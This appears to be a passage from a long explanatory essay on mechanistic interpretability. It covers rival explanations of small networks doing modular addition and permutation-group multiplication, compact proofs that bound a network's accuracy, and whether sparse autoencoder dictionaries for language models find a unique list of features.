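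The researchers found the same with Pythia, a family of language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The model with 410 million parameters began to manage the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map achieved nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their IIA roughly followed the model's performance.

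An untrained model doesn't meet the theorem's last condition, because it can't do the task. The researchers had trained the maps to make the model's outputs match the algorithm's, so the maps had presumably learned to do part of the task themselves. But when the researchers tested a map on sentences with names missing from its training data, IIA was low. So the map passed the use test on familiar names but failed the reach test.

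Allowing only linear maps removes most of this freedom. A rotation applies the same rule to all activations, so we can't choose a separate result for each mixture, and a wrong hypothesis has a real chance of failing. But we then have to assume that the network stores each variable along its own directions. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that cast doubt on this, including one in which language models arranged the days of the week in a circle. Geiger and colleagues describe such cases as multidimensional linear features. As of 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly. Linear maps aren't completely safe either, since their IIA was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy on the task.

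Another approach would be to treat the map as part of the explanation and apply the length test. A map with a separate entry for every mixture would make the explanation very long. But this approach requires deciding how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide that.

### Whether there has to be one explanation

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that uniqueness doesn't matter. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Perhaps an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. This seems reasonable as long as the rival explanations have the same consequences for everything one wants to do. But for someone who plans to edit neuron q in the example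 above, it matters whether q is OR or AND.

Some explanations that seem to compete describe the same process at different levels. For example, we could treat p and q together as a single variable, the number of ones in the input, and say that the network outputs 1 when that number is 1. This is compatible with describing p as the OR of the inputs and q as their AND, because the number of ones determines both.

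In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) turn this idea into a test. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks without interpreting either, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour. They check whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variants or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear transformation can turn one into the other with little error. If both networks work the same way, a network's own variants should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If its own variants are always closer, the score is 0.

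They tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 for pairs that combined sorting with counting. The pattern was similar for language models completing sentences like the one about the mango. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this task, and the average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them.

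This method only partly solves the problem of rival explanations. It can show that two sorting algorithms have more in common with each other than with counting, but sorting and counting are still different explanations of the same behaviour. The result also depends on the level of description. For example, every accurate network implements an interpretation that specifies only the right answers. The method relies on a linear measure of closeness, and for the language models, the researchers needed to know the circuit before they could make variants.

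Evidence from language models is mixed on whether rival circuits are really different. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Pythia models on copying a sequence, with common words in some tests and rare words in others. An automated method extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare words contained different connections, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. The same method did detect a difference in small networks trained to use two different rules. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make when analysing a network and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

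If several explanations remain, one could choose the simplest. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes choosing the one with the shortest description among those that are faithful enough. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because it involves one more neuron than another.

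*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a tiny network to show that the simplest circuit can also be hard to find. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network's three hidden neurons all equal the input x, and its output is the first neuron minus the second plus the third, which is also x. Removing any one neuron changes the output to 0 or 2x, so a method that removes neurons one at a time will keep all three. But if we remove the first two together, the third alone still gives x.

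The first neuron alone also gives x, so two equally small circuits tie on the length test. The third neuron does better on the reach test, which covers a wider range of inputs, because the first two neurons replace negative values with 0 and the third does not. For an input of −1, the whole network and the third neuron alone both output −1, while the first neuron alone outputs 0.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend combining several kinds of evidence. An intervention may show that a component matters without showing what it does, so they advise researchers to test competing accounts where their predictions differ. They also suggest looking for what stays the same when a network is retrained or its size changes, since that may be a more abstract feature of the computation than any particular component. Their examples include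 dictionaries of features extracted from language models, which vary from one attempt to the next, and rival accounts of networks trained to multiply elements of a group.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Sometimes two networks with identical behaviour clearly work differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. One can also draw a picture of what each hidden neuron computes.

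One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from a set of 15 and letting the program randomly change the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues trained the other by gradient descent, the usual training method, to reproduce the finished skull. This second network had the same arrangement of layers but started from random weights. The two skull pictures look the same.

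In the Picbreeder network, the left and right sides match from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are disorderly, and the symmetry appears only in the output. The researchers changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, this could open the mouth or make the skull wink, and the picture usually remained a recognizable skull. In the trained network, it produced meaningless distortions. Symmetry therefore fails the necessity test, because a network can draw this skull without representing it. But a small change to the network that does represent symmetry can produce other skulls, much as varying the key property in one of Steiner's explanatory proofs leads to related theorems.

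To check whether the trained network represents the symmetry in a form that is hard to see, Kumar and colleagues looked at its activations along different directions and changed many weights at once in random combinations. The network still seemed disorganized. A complicated enough alignment map might well find a "symmetry" variable in it, but the weight experiments avoid that problem because they don't use an alignment map.

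The comparison may be weak evidence about how networks usually differ. People had chosen the Picbreeder network's ancestors over many rounds of random changes, and this selection favoured networks that still drew something recognizable after a change. The other network was trained with gradient descent only to match one picture.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models also use several separate mechanisms where one would be enough. As part of their evidence, they report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, gave the correct total for 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but a wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three. Six trials are weak evidence, and the researchers accept that such errors can disappear in larger models. But correct answers wouldn't show that a model has a single mechanism for addition, just as a perfect skull doesn't show that a network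 represents symmetry. An interchange intervention would be more informative. It would copy the partial sum from a question about pencils into a question about chickens, to test whether the total changes by the right amount.

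## Networks that multiply in a group: judging rival explanations by the proofs they yield

More than one explanation of the XOR networks passed the same intervention test. A similar dispute arose over networks that learn modular addition, where numbers wrap around at a fixed modulus, as hours do on a clock (modulo 7, 3 + 5 is 1). For some related networks, researchers have compared rival explanations by turning each one into a proof about the network's accuracy.

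### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input, as well as ordinary layers of neurons. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorized these and only much later began to get the other pairs right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

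Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the method works like this:

1. Give each number from 0 to 6 an angle, in steps of a seventh of a turn (51.4°). This puts 3 at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. Store each angle as a cosine and a sine, which gives (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (−0.22, −0.97) for 5.
2. Use the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. The cosine is (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, and the sine is (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78. These belong to the angle 51.4°, which is where 1 sits.
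3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this position. The highest score wins.

On one circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, so the network adds up the scores from several circles. At frequency 2, each step is two sevenths of a turn, so different wrong answers score nearly as high as the right one.

| Possible answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
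|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The network for modulus 113 used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Waves at these frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing any one of them made the network perform much worse, while removing all the other frequencies reduced its error by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas, each built from a single frequency, and its accuracy didn't change. The five frequencies therefore do well on the use test.

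### Midpoints instead of angles

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. The standard kind seemed to use rotation, which they call the Clock algorithm. In the other kind, they fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight. It also placed the numbers on circles, but seemed to use the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which they call the Pizza algorithm.

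Modulo 7, the pairs 3 and 5, 0 and 1, 2 and 6, and 4 and 4 add up to 1. Their midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Every other answer has its own line at a different angle, so the network can get the answer by finding the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

If w is the angle of one step, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

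- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c)).
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is small when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Other circles can compensate, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the fixed-attention network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three. For single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's output scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

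On this evidence, two networks can have the same behaviour and the same starting point but different intermediate concepts. Zhong and colleagues could also move networks from one algorithm to the other by adjusting the attention. They found that some networks contained several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm.

### What stays the same from one network to another

Networks that use the same algorithm still differ in their frequencies. When the modulus is prime, nothing in the task makes one frequency better than another. If we double every number modulo 7, for example, all the addition facts remain true, so 3 + 5 = 1 becomes 6 + 3 = 2. A circle at frequency 2 is a circle at frequency 1 for the doubled numbers, so both frequencies suit addition equally well. The choice between them is arbitrary, like the choice of which two bits the parity network compares first. It is less arbitrary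 when the modulus is not prime. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks that add modulo 66 tend to use frequencies that divide 66.

McCracken and colleagues propose that the Clock, the Pizza and other variants all carry out one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that we can identify any number from 0 to 14 by its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5. For example, only 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, so 14 is the intersection of two cosets.

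A prime such as 7 has no smaller factors to use in this way. But a neuron can respond to an approximate coset, which is a set of numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles. At frequency 1, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 are neighbours. At frequency 2, the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so 4, 1 and 5 are neighbours. The numbers in each set are the ones that score at least 0.62 at that frequency in the table above. Only 1 belongs to both sets. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments with networks of up to four layers fit this. The exception is a network with a single hidden layer that doesn't learn its own encoding of the inputs. It uses every available frequency, and the researchers don't know why.

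Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock and Pizza networks are nearly the same. They looked at the values the first layer of neurons receives, before the layer replaces negative values with zero. In a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation for the circle they examined, and the points formed the disc of midpoints expected from the Pizza algorithm. The pattern was similar across hundreds of networks they trained themselves. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise naturally.

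That doesn't remove every difference. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score for the right answer depended on the distance between the two inputs, on a scale from 0 (strong dependence) to 1 (none). Their Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85. The networks may start the same way and diverge later.

Whether networks share an intermediate concept therefore depends on how we describe the concept. The frequencies vary from one training run to the next, and researchers disagree about how the two points combine. The circle appears much more consistently. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar periodic features in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. But Zhong and colleagues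 also found networks that used lines or more complicated curves.

A more abstract description is more likely to recur across networks because it is less specific. Approximate cosets are still informative, since they rule out a network that just stores a table of answers and lead to a prediction about the number of frequencies.

A concept can also recur without researchers noticing. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies because researchers had arranged the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. We can multiply 2 by 6 by adding their positions in this list. Counting from 0, 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3. The positions add to 5, and the number at position 5 is 5, which is 12 modulo 7. When researchers arrange the numbers in this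 order, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding on a circle. This recoding is more trustworthy than the flexible alignment maps discussed earlier, because it comes from the arithmetic of the task and nobody fitted it to the network.

### Permutations, cosets and representations

The numbers 0 to 6 form a group under addition modulo 7. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the same set. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. When we combine three elements in a given order, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair we combine first.

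The 120 ways of rearranging five objects, or permutations, form a group called S₅. We combine two permutations by carrying out one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters. The network receives two permutations and has to output their combination.

Cosets are more varied here than in modular addition. The 24 permutations that leave the object in place 1 where it is form a smaller group inside S₅. The 24 that move it to place 2 form a coset of that smaller group, as do the 24 that move it to place 3, and so on. Counting the smaller group itself, there are five cosets, which divide up all 120 permutations.

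A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers that describes a transformation of space, such as a rotation. Rotations in steps of a seventh of a turn represent addition modulo 7. Two representations of S₅ are important here:

- The sign representation uses the number 1 for a permutation made from an even number of swaps and −1 for one made from an odd number.
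- The standard representation takes five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space and moves them around as the permutation moves the objects. For three objects, the points would be the corners of a triangle.

Both are irreducible, which means that they don't split into smaller representations.

### Two accounts of the same networks

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the rotation algorithm to all finite groups. They argue that a network turns the inputs a and b into matrices and multiplies them to get the matrix for ab. It then scores each possible answer c by multiplying this matrix by the matrix for the inverse of c and adding up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum, called the trace, is largest when c equals ab. For modular addition, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock score. For the standard representation of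 S₅, the group of permutations of five objects, it is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and an answer with two objects swapped scores 2.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network for S₅, the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Keeping only this part of the scores reduced the network's error by 70%. The network encoded its inputs in only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions. But networks differed in which representations they learned and in what order. The results therefore supported weak universality but not strong universality.

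Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks for S₅ and S₆, the group of permutations of six objects, and described a different algorithm. In their account, each neuron receives one number from each input permutation. The two numbers cancel if the combined permutation belongs to a particular coset, such as the permutations that move the object in place 1 to place 3. If they don't cancel, the neuron can switch on and raise the scores of answers outside the coset. They tested this account by intervening on their networks.

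Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found gaps in both accounts. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how neurons that only add numbers and replace negative values with zero could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues hadn't specified the weights closely enough. Many sets of weights cancel at the right times, and some would make a network perform badly. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and the results pointed in the same direction as before, so passing the use test was weak evidence in this case.

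### How the neurons work together

Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier accounts described single neurons correctly but missed how the neurons combine. In their own account, the computation for the standard representation amounts to comparing places.

Suppose we apply a permutation y and then a permutation x. Each pair of a starting place and a finishing place has one neuron, which compares the place to which y sends the object at the start with the place from which x moves an object to the finish. The combined permutation takes the object from that start to that finish exactly when these two places are the same. The neuron subtracts the first place's number from the second's, replaces a negative difference with 0, and lowers the score of every answer that includes this move by the result.

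For example, let y swap the objects in places 1 and 2, and let x then swap those in places 2 and 3. The table gives the values of the nine neurons.

| Starting place | y sends it to | Finish at 1 (x fills it from 1) | Finish at 2 (x fills it from 3) | Finish at 3 (x fills it from 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct answer moves 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2, so its penalty is 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. The answer that leaves everything in place has a penalty of 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. All five wrong answers have a penalty of at least 1. For any number of objects, only the correct answer has a penalty of 0, because a wrong answer amounts to rearranging the intermediate places, and any rearrangement moves at least one of them to a higher number. All the neurons in a trained network have to use the same numbering for the places, but it doesn't have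 to be 1, 2 and 3.

Each neuron concerns a coset, as in Stander and colleagues' account, and its weights come from a single representation, as in Chughtai and colleagues' account. Wu and colleagues add the concept of the set of points that the representation moves around. This set determines how many neurons there should be and how their weights must fit together.

The account also explains a result it wasn't designed for, which counts in its favour on the reach test. S₅ has another four-dimensional representation, obtained by multiplying the standard one by the sign. Networks learn it much less often, although the two have the same dimension. The smallest suitable set of points for this representation has ten members instead of five. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of points, so it needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

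### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A researcher turns an explanation into a computer program that examines a network's weights and calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy, such as "at least 95%". The bound has to be valid even if the explanation is wrong. The researcher then judges the explanation by how close the bound is to the true accuracy and how much computation the program needs.

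Running the network on every input always gives its exact accuracy, but it takes a lot of computation. Stating that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation but is useless. A good explanation offers a better compromise between precision and computation. This is the length test with an agreed list of steps, since length is measured by the amount of arithmetic a computer has to do. The concepts in the explanation serve as lemmas.

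For the group networks, the calculation has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to construct an idealized network.
2. For each input, find a margin by which the idealized network's score for the right answer is sure to beat its score for every wrong answer.
3. Find a limit on how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of these right.

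If the explanation uses a wrong concept, the idealized network will differ greatly from the real one, and the limit in step 3 may exceed the margin. If the explanation is missing a concept, the proof may have to allow for cases that never occur. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to the score of the right answer for even inputs and subtracts 10 for odd inputs, while another part does the opposite. The two parts always cancel. But someone who doesn't know that both parts depend on whether the input is even has to allow for both subtracting 10 at once. They can accept this worst case, which makes the bound loose, or check every input, which takes a lot of computation.

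### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues first tried the method on 151 small transformers that pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs right. Each network has one attention layer and no ordinary layers of neurons. It attends to each number about 3.4 times as much as to the number one below it, so 20 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as 10. The network then copies whatever it attends to.

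The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which use this explanation to different degrees.

| Strategy | Average guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also group the smaller numbers together | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
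| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention calculation as far as possible | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

The last column counts the values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the explanation is right. For the first strategy, this is the number of inputs multiplied by the 64 output scores.

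The strategy of checking only inputs with at most three different numbers works because attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right when the smaller numbers are all 7s and when they are all 12s, a mixture of 7s and 12s can't make it wrong. The resulting proof takes about four million times less computation, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Attention also depends mainly on a number's size, so a proof can group the smaller numbers and check only the worst one in each group.

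The two versions that guarantee 70.2% and 34.9% both add up worst cases for separate parts of the network. The cruder version does so even if the two worst cases would require the same number to have two different values. The better version avoids most of this problem by using one additional fact, that one of the parts hardly depends on one of its inputs.

The bounds were also tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better. In some networks, attention depended almost entirely on a number's size, while in others it depended slightly more on other things. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, these differences accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound, although the proofs took the same amount of computation.

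### Scores for the group accounts

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and compared three ways of bounding their accuracy. Running a network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. The proof based on the researchers' own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network.

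For about half of the networks, Wu and colleagues' own account also guaranteed nothing. When they inspected these networks, they found that many didn't fit the account. In some, the neurons didn't all use the same numbering of places, and in others, the neurons for some pairs of places were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The loose bounds had therefore exposed real gaps in their understanding, even though every network satisfied the two earlier accounts' descriptions of single neurons.

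The 0% is weaker evidence against the coset account than it may seem, because the account is informal and its critics had to decide what it implied before they could turn it into a program. They assumed the worst about everything it leaves open, and they accept that some of these assumptions may have been too harsh. They also regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation but a loose bound as only weak evidence against it. Their own proof takes about two thirds less computation than running every input, which is a modest saving, partly because S₅ is small. The computation needed to run every input grows with the cube of the number of permutations, while the computation for their proof grows with the square, so the saving should be greater for larger groups.

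### Noise that has no explanation

A bound can also be loose when there is no concept to find. The weights of a trained network contain many small irregularities that don't seem to do anything. Suppose 100 of them each change a score by 0.1, up or down. If the directions are random, the total change will usually be around 1 in either direction. But a proof has to allow for a change of 10, unless it shows that they can't all point the same way.

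Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the matrices that control attention. Simplifying each matrix introduced only a small error. But when they assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They could have avoided this by multiplying out the matrices, but that would have made the proof longer. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. If so, a good explanation of a network's algorithm may produce a poor bound. They suggest replacing strict guarantees with heuristic arguments, which treat errors as independent unless there is a reason not to.

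### Explanatory virtues

Proofs measure only some of what people want from an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with the dispute between the representation and coset accounts and draw on philosophy of science for a broader list of criteria. They call these explanatory virtues, by which they mean properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Several are close to the tests used here:

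- Fruitfulness is the probability that the explanation gives to observations that weren't available when someone proposed it. This is similar to the reach test.
- Simplicity resembles the length test, but it has three possible measures: the number of things the explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently.
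- Co-explanation is how much better the explanation predicts observations together than it would if we treated each one separately.
- An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it either makes it fit the data less well or adds more complexity than the improvement is worth.
- A nomological explanation appeals to general laws, in this case laws about neural networks.

For two observations, co-explanation is the logarithm of P(both)/(P(first) × P(second)), where P is the probability according to the explanation. Suppose an explanation gives equal probability to a network carrying out a before b and b before a, but implies that the network always uses the same order. For inputs where the order matters, each output has a probability of 1/2. Two outputs that fit the same order have a joint probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4, so the ratio is 2.

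Wu and colleagues' objection to the coset account was, in effect, that it is too easy to vary. It left so much open about the weights that it could fit many different networks, including bad ones. Their own account specifies the number of neurons and how the neurons' weights are related, so it is easier to refute, and they did find networks that it didn't fit.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four methods: clustering similar inputs or activations, extracting a dictionary of features, finding circuits, and compact proofs. They find that current methods often neglect simplicity, co-explanation and general laws. Circuit researchers, for example, usually explain one task at a time and pay little attention to how circuits for related tasks fit together. Compact proofs do well on many of the virtues, but researchers can use them only to evaluate explanations found by other means.

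The ratings depend on the judgement of two people, one of whom, Jaburi, also worked on the group study. The framework includes no rule for weighing one virtue against another, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe finding the right measure of simplicity as an open question. The framework therefore gives researchers a clearer list of reasons to prefer an explanation but no procedure for settling a dispute.

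In their earlier paper on the philosophy of interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which neural networks generalize to new data. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the principle is true. The group networks give it some support, because a network found an algorithm that nobody had taught it and people eventually worked out what it was. But this took three research teams and an existing branch of mathematics, and the task had a complete mathematical description. Even if the principle is true, networks could still be hard to verify, because it concerns only the algorithm and not the noise around it.

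### How far the method has gone

All the guarantees above are for networks with one attention layer or one hidden layer. Gross and colleagues repeated their experiment on another 604 transformers that find the largest of a different number of inputs, and Wu and colleagues obtained similar proofs for permutations of four objects. According to Wu and colleagues, Yip and others treated the neurons in a modular addition network as approximating the area under a curve, and used this to bound the network's error in linear time. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi still described scaling compact proofs to much larger models as an open problem. Larger models contain more noise, partly because they store many features in overlapping directions.

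Language models are also harder to prove things about, because a proof about accuracy needs an exact definition of a correct output. "The largest of these four numbers" is such a definition, but nobody has one for a helpful answer or an honest report. Researchers could instead prove something about a narrower behaviour that they can define, such as whether a model copies a name correctly. They would still have to find the concepts the model uses for it, and they can't work out in advance what those concepts should be.

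## Feature dictionaries for language models: whether there is one correct list of concepts

Many neurons in language models seem to respond to unrelated things, which makes it hard to treat each neuron as one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. Many researchers therefore began training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find those directions.

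### From activations to dictionary entries

A sparse autoencoder describes a set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary. Each entry is a direction in activation space. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the calculation in two steps, where x is the list of activations:

1. The encoder computes f = σ(W₁x + b₁). For each entry, it takes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant. The function σ then typically replaces negative results with 0. This gives each entry a strength.
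2. The decoder computes x̂ = W₂f + b₂. It multiplies each entry's direction by its strength, adds up the results and adds a constant. The total, x̂, is the reconstruction of x.

Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using many entries. S(f) is often the sum of the strengths, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions have no such penalty. TopK autoencoders, for example, keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to 0.

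Suppose a layer has only two activations, λ is 0.1, and the constants in the decoder are 0. The dictionary has an entry for "blue" with direction (1, 0), one for "square" with direction (0, 1) and one for "blue square" with direction (0.6, 0.8). There are several ways to describe the activations (3, 4).

| Entries and strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
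| Square 4 | (0, 4) | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| Blue 3, square 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Blue square 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The "blue square" entry gives the lowest loss because it replaces two entries. It would still do so if the activations were (3.2, 3.9). Using it with a strength of 5 would leave a squared error of 0.05, for a loss of 0.55, while an exact reconstruction from "blue" and "square" would have a loss of 0.71.

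### A complete list of features

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without being given a list of concepts, yet many of the entries respond to something recognizable. This encouraged the hope that the entries are the units the model itself uses. Anthropic's researchers conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain the "true features". Leask and colleagues call such a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no entry breaks down into smaller ones).

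According to Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, safety researchers hoped to check every feature in a model and confirm, for instance, that the model would never lie. They would need a complete list to do this, because an incomplete one might omit the feature involved in lying.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

If there is one correct list of concepts, a dictionary should stop changing once it is large enough to hold that list. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries. They also studied two existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 entries. For GPT-2, the average squared error fell from 2.72 with the smallest dictionary to 1.14 with the largest, even though the number of entries active at once rose only from about 35 to 44.

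To find out what information the larger dictionaries had that the smaller ones lacked, the researchers inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the error falls, the new entry carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now counted twice.

Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 were new, meaning they had no close counterpart in the smallest. The researchers measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two entries that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. One of the new entries responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest entries in the smallest dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3.

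Other entries recombined old information. The researchers treated the 49,152 directions in one dictionary as if they were activations and trained a second sparse autoencoder, with 2,304 entries, on them. The second autoencoder described each direction with an average of about four of its own entries. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital E. These parts resembled the entries in ordinary dictionaries of about the same size as the second one. When the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of an entry's parts, it picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

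This is good evidence that the directions have parts, but weaker evidence that the model computes with those parts. The breakdown accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. A model might detect Einstein in a single step and still place the "Einstein" direction near "scientist", because later layers process scientists similarly.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is a common change in which one entry in a small dictionary becomes several more specific entries in a larger one. For example, a small dictionary might have one entry that responds to all words starting with L, while a larger one might have separate entries for capital and lowercase L. In Anthropic's work, an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary, with one responding to letters, one to digits and one to encoded text.

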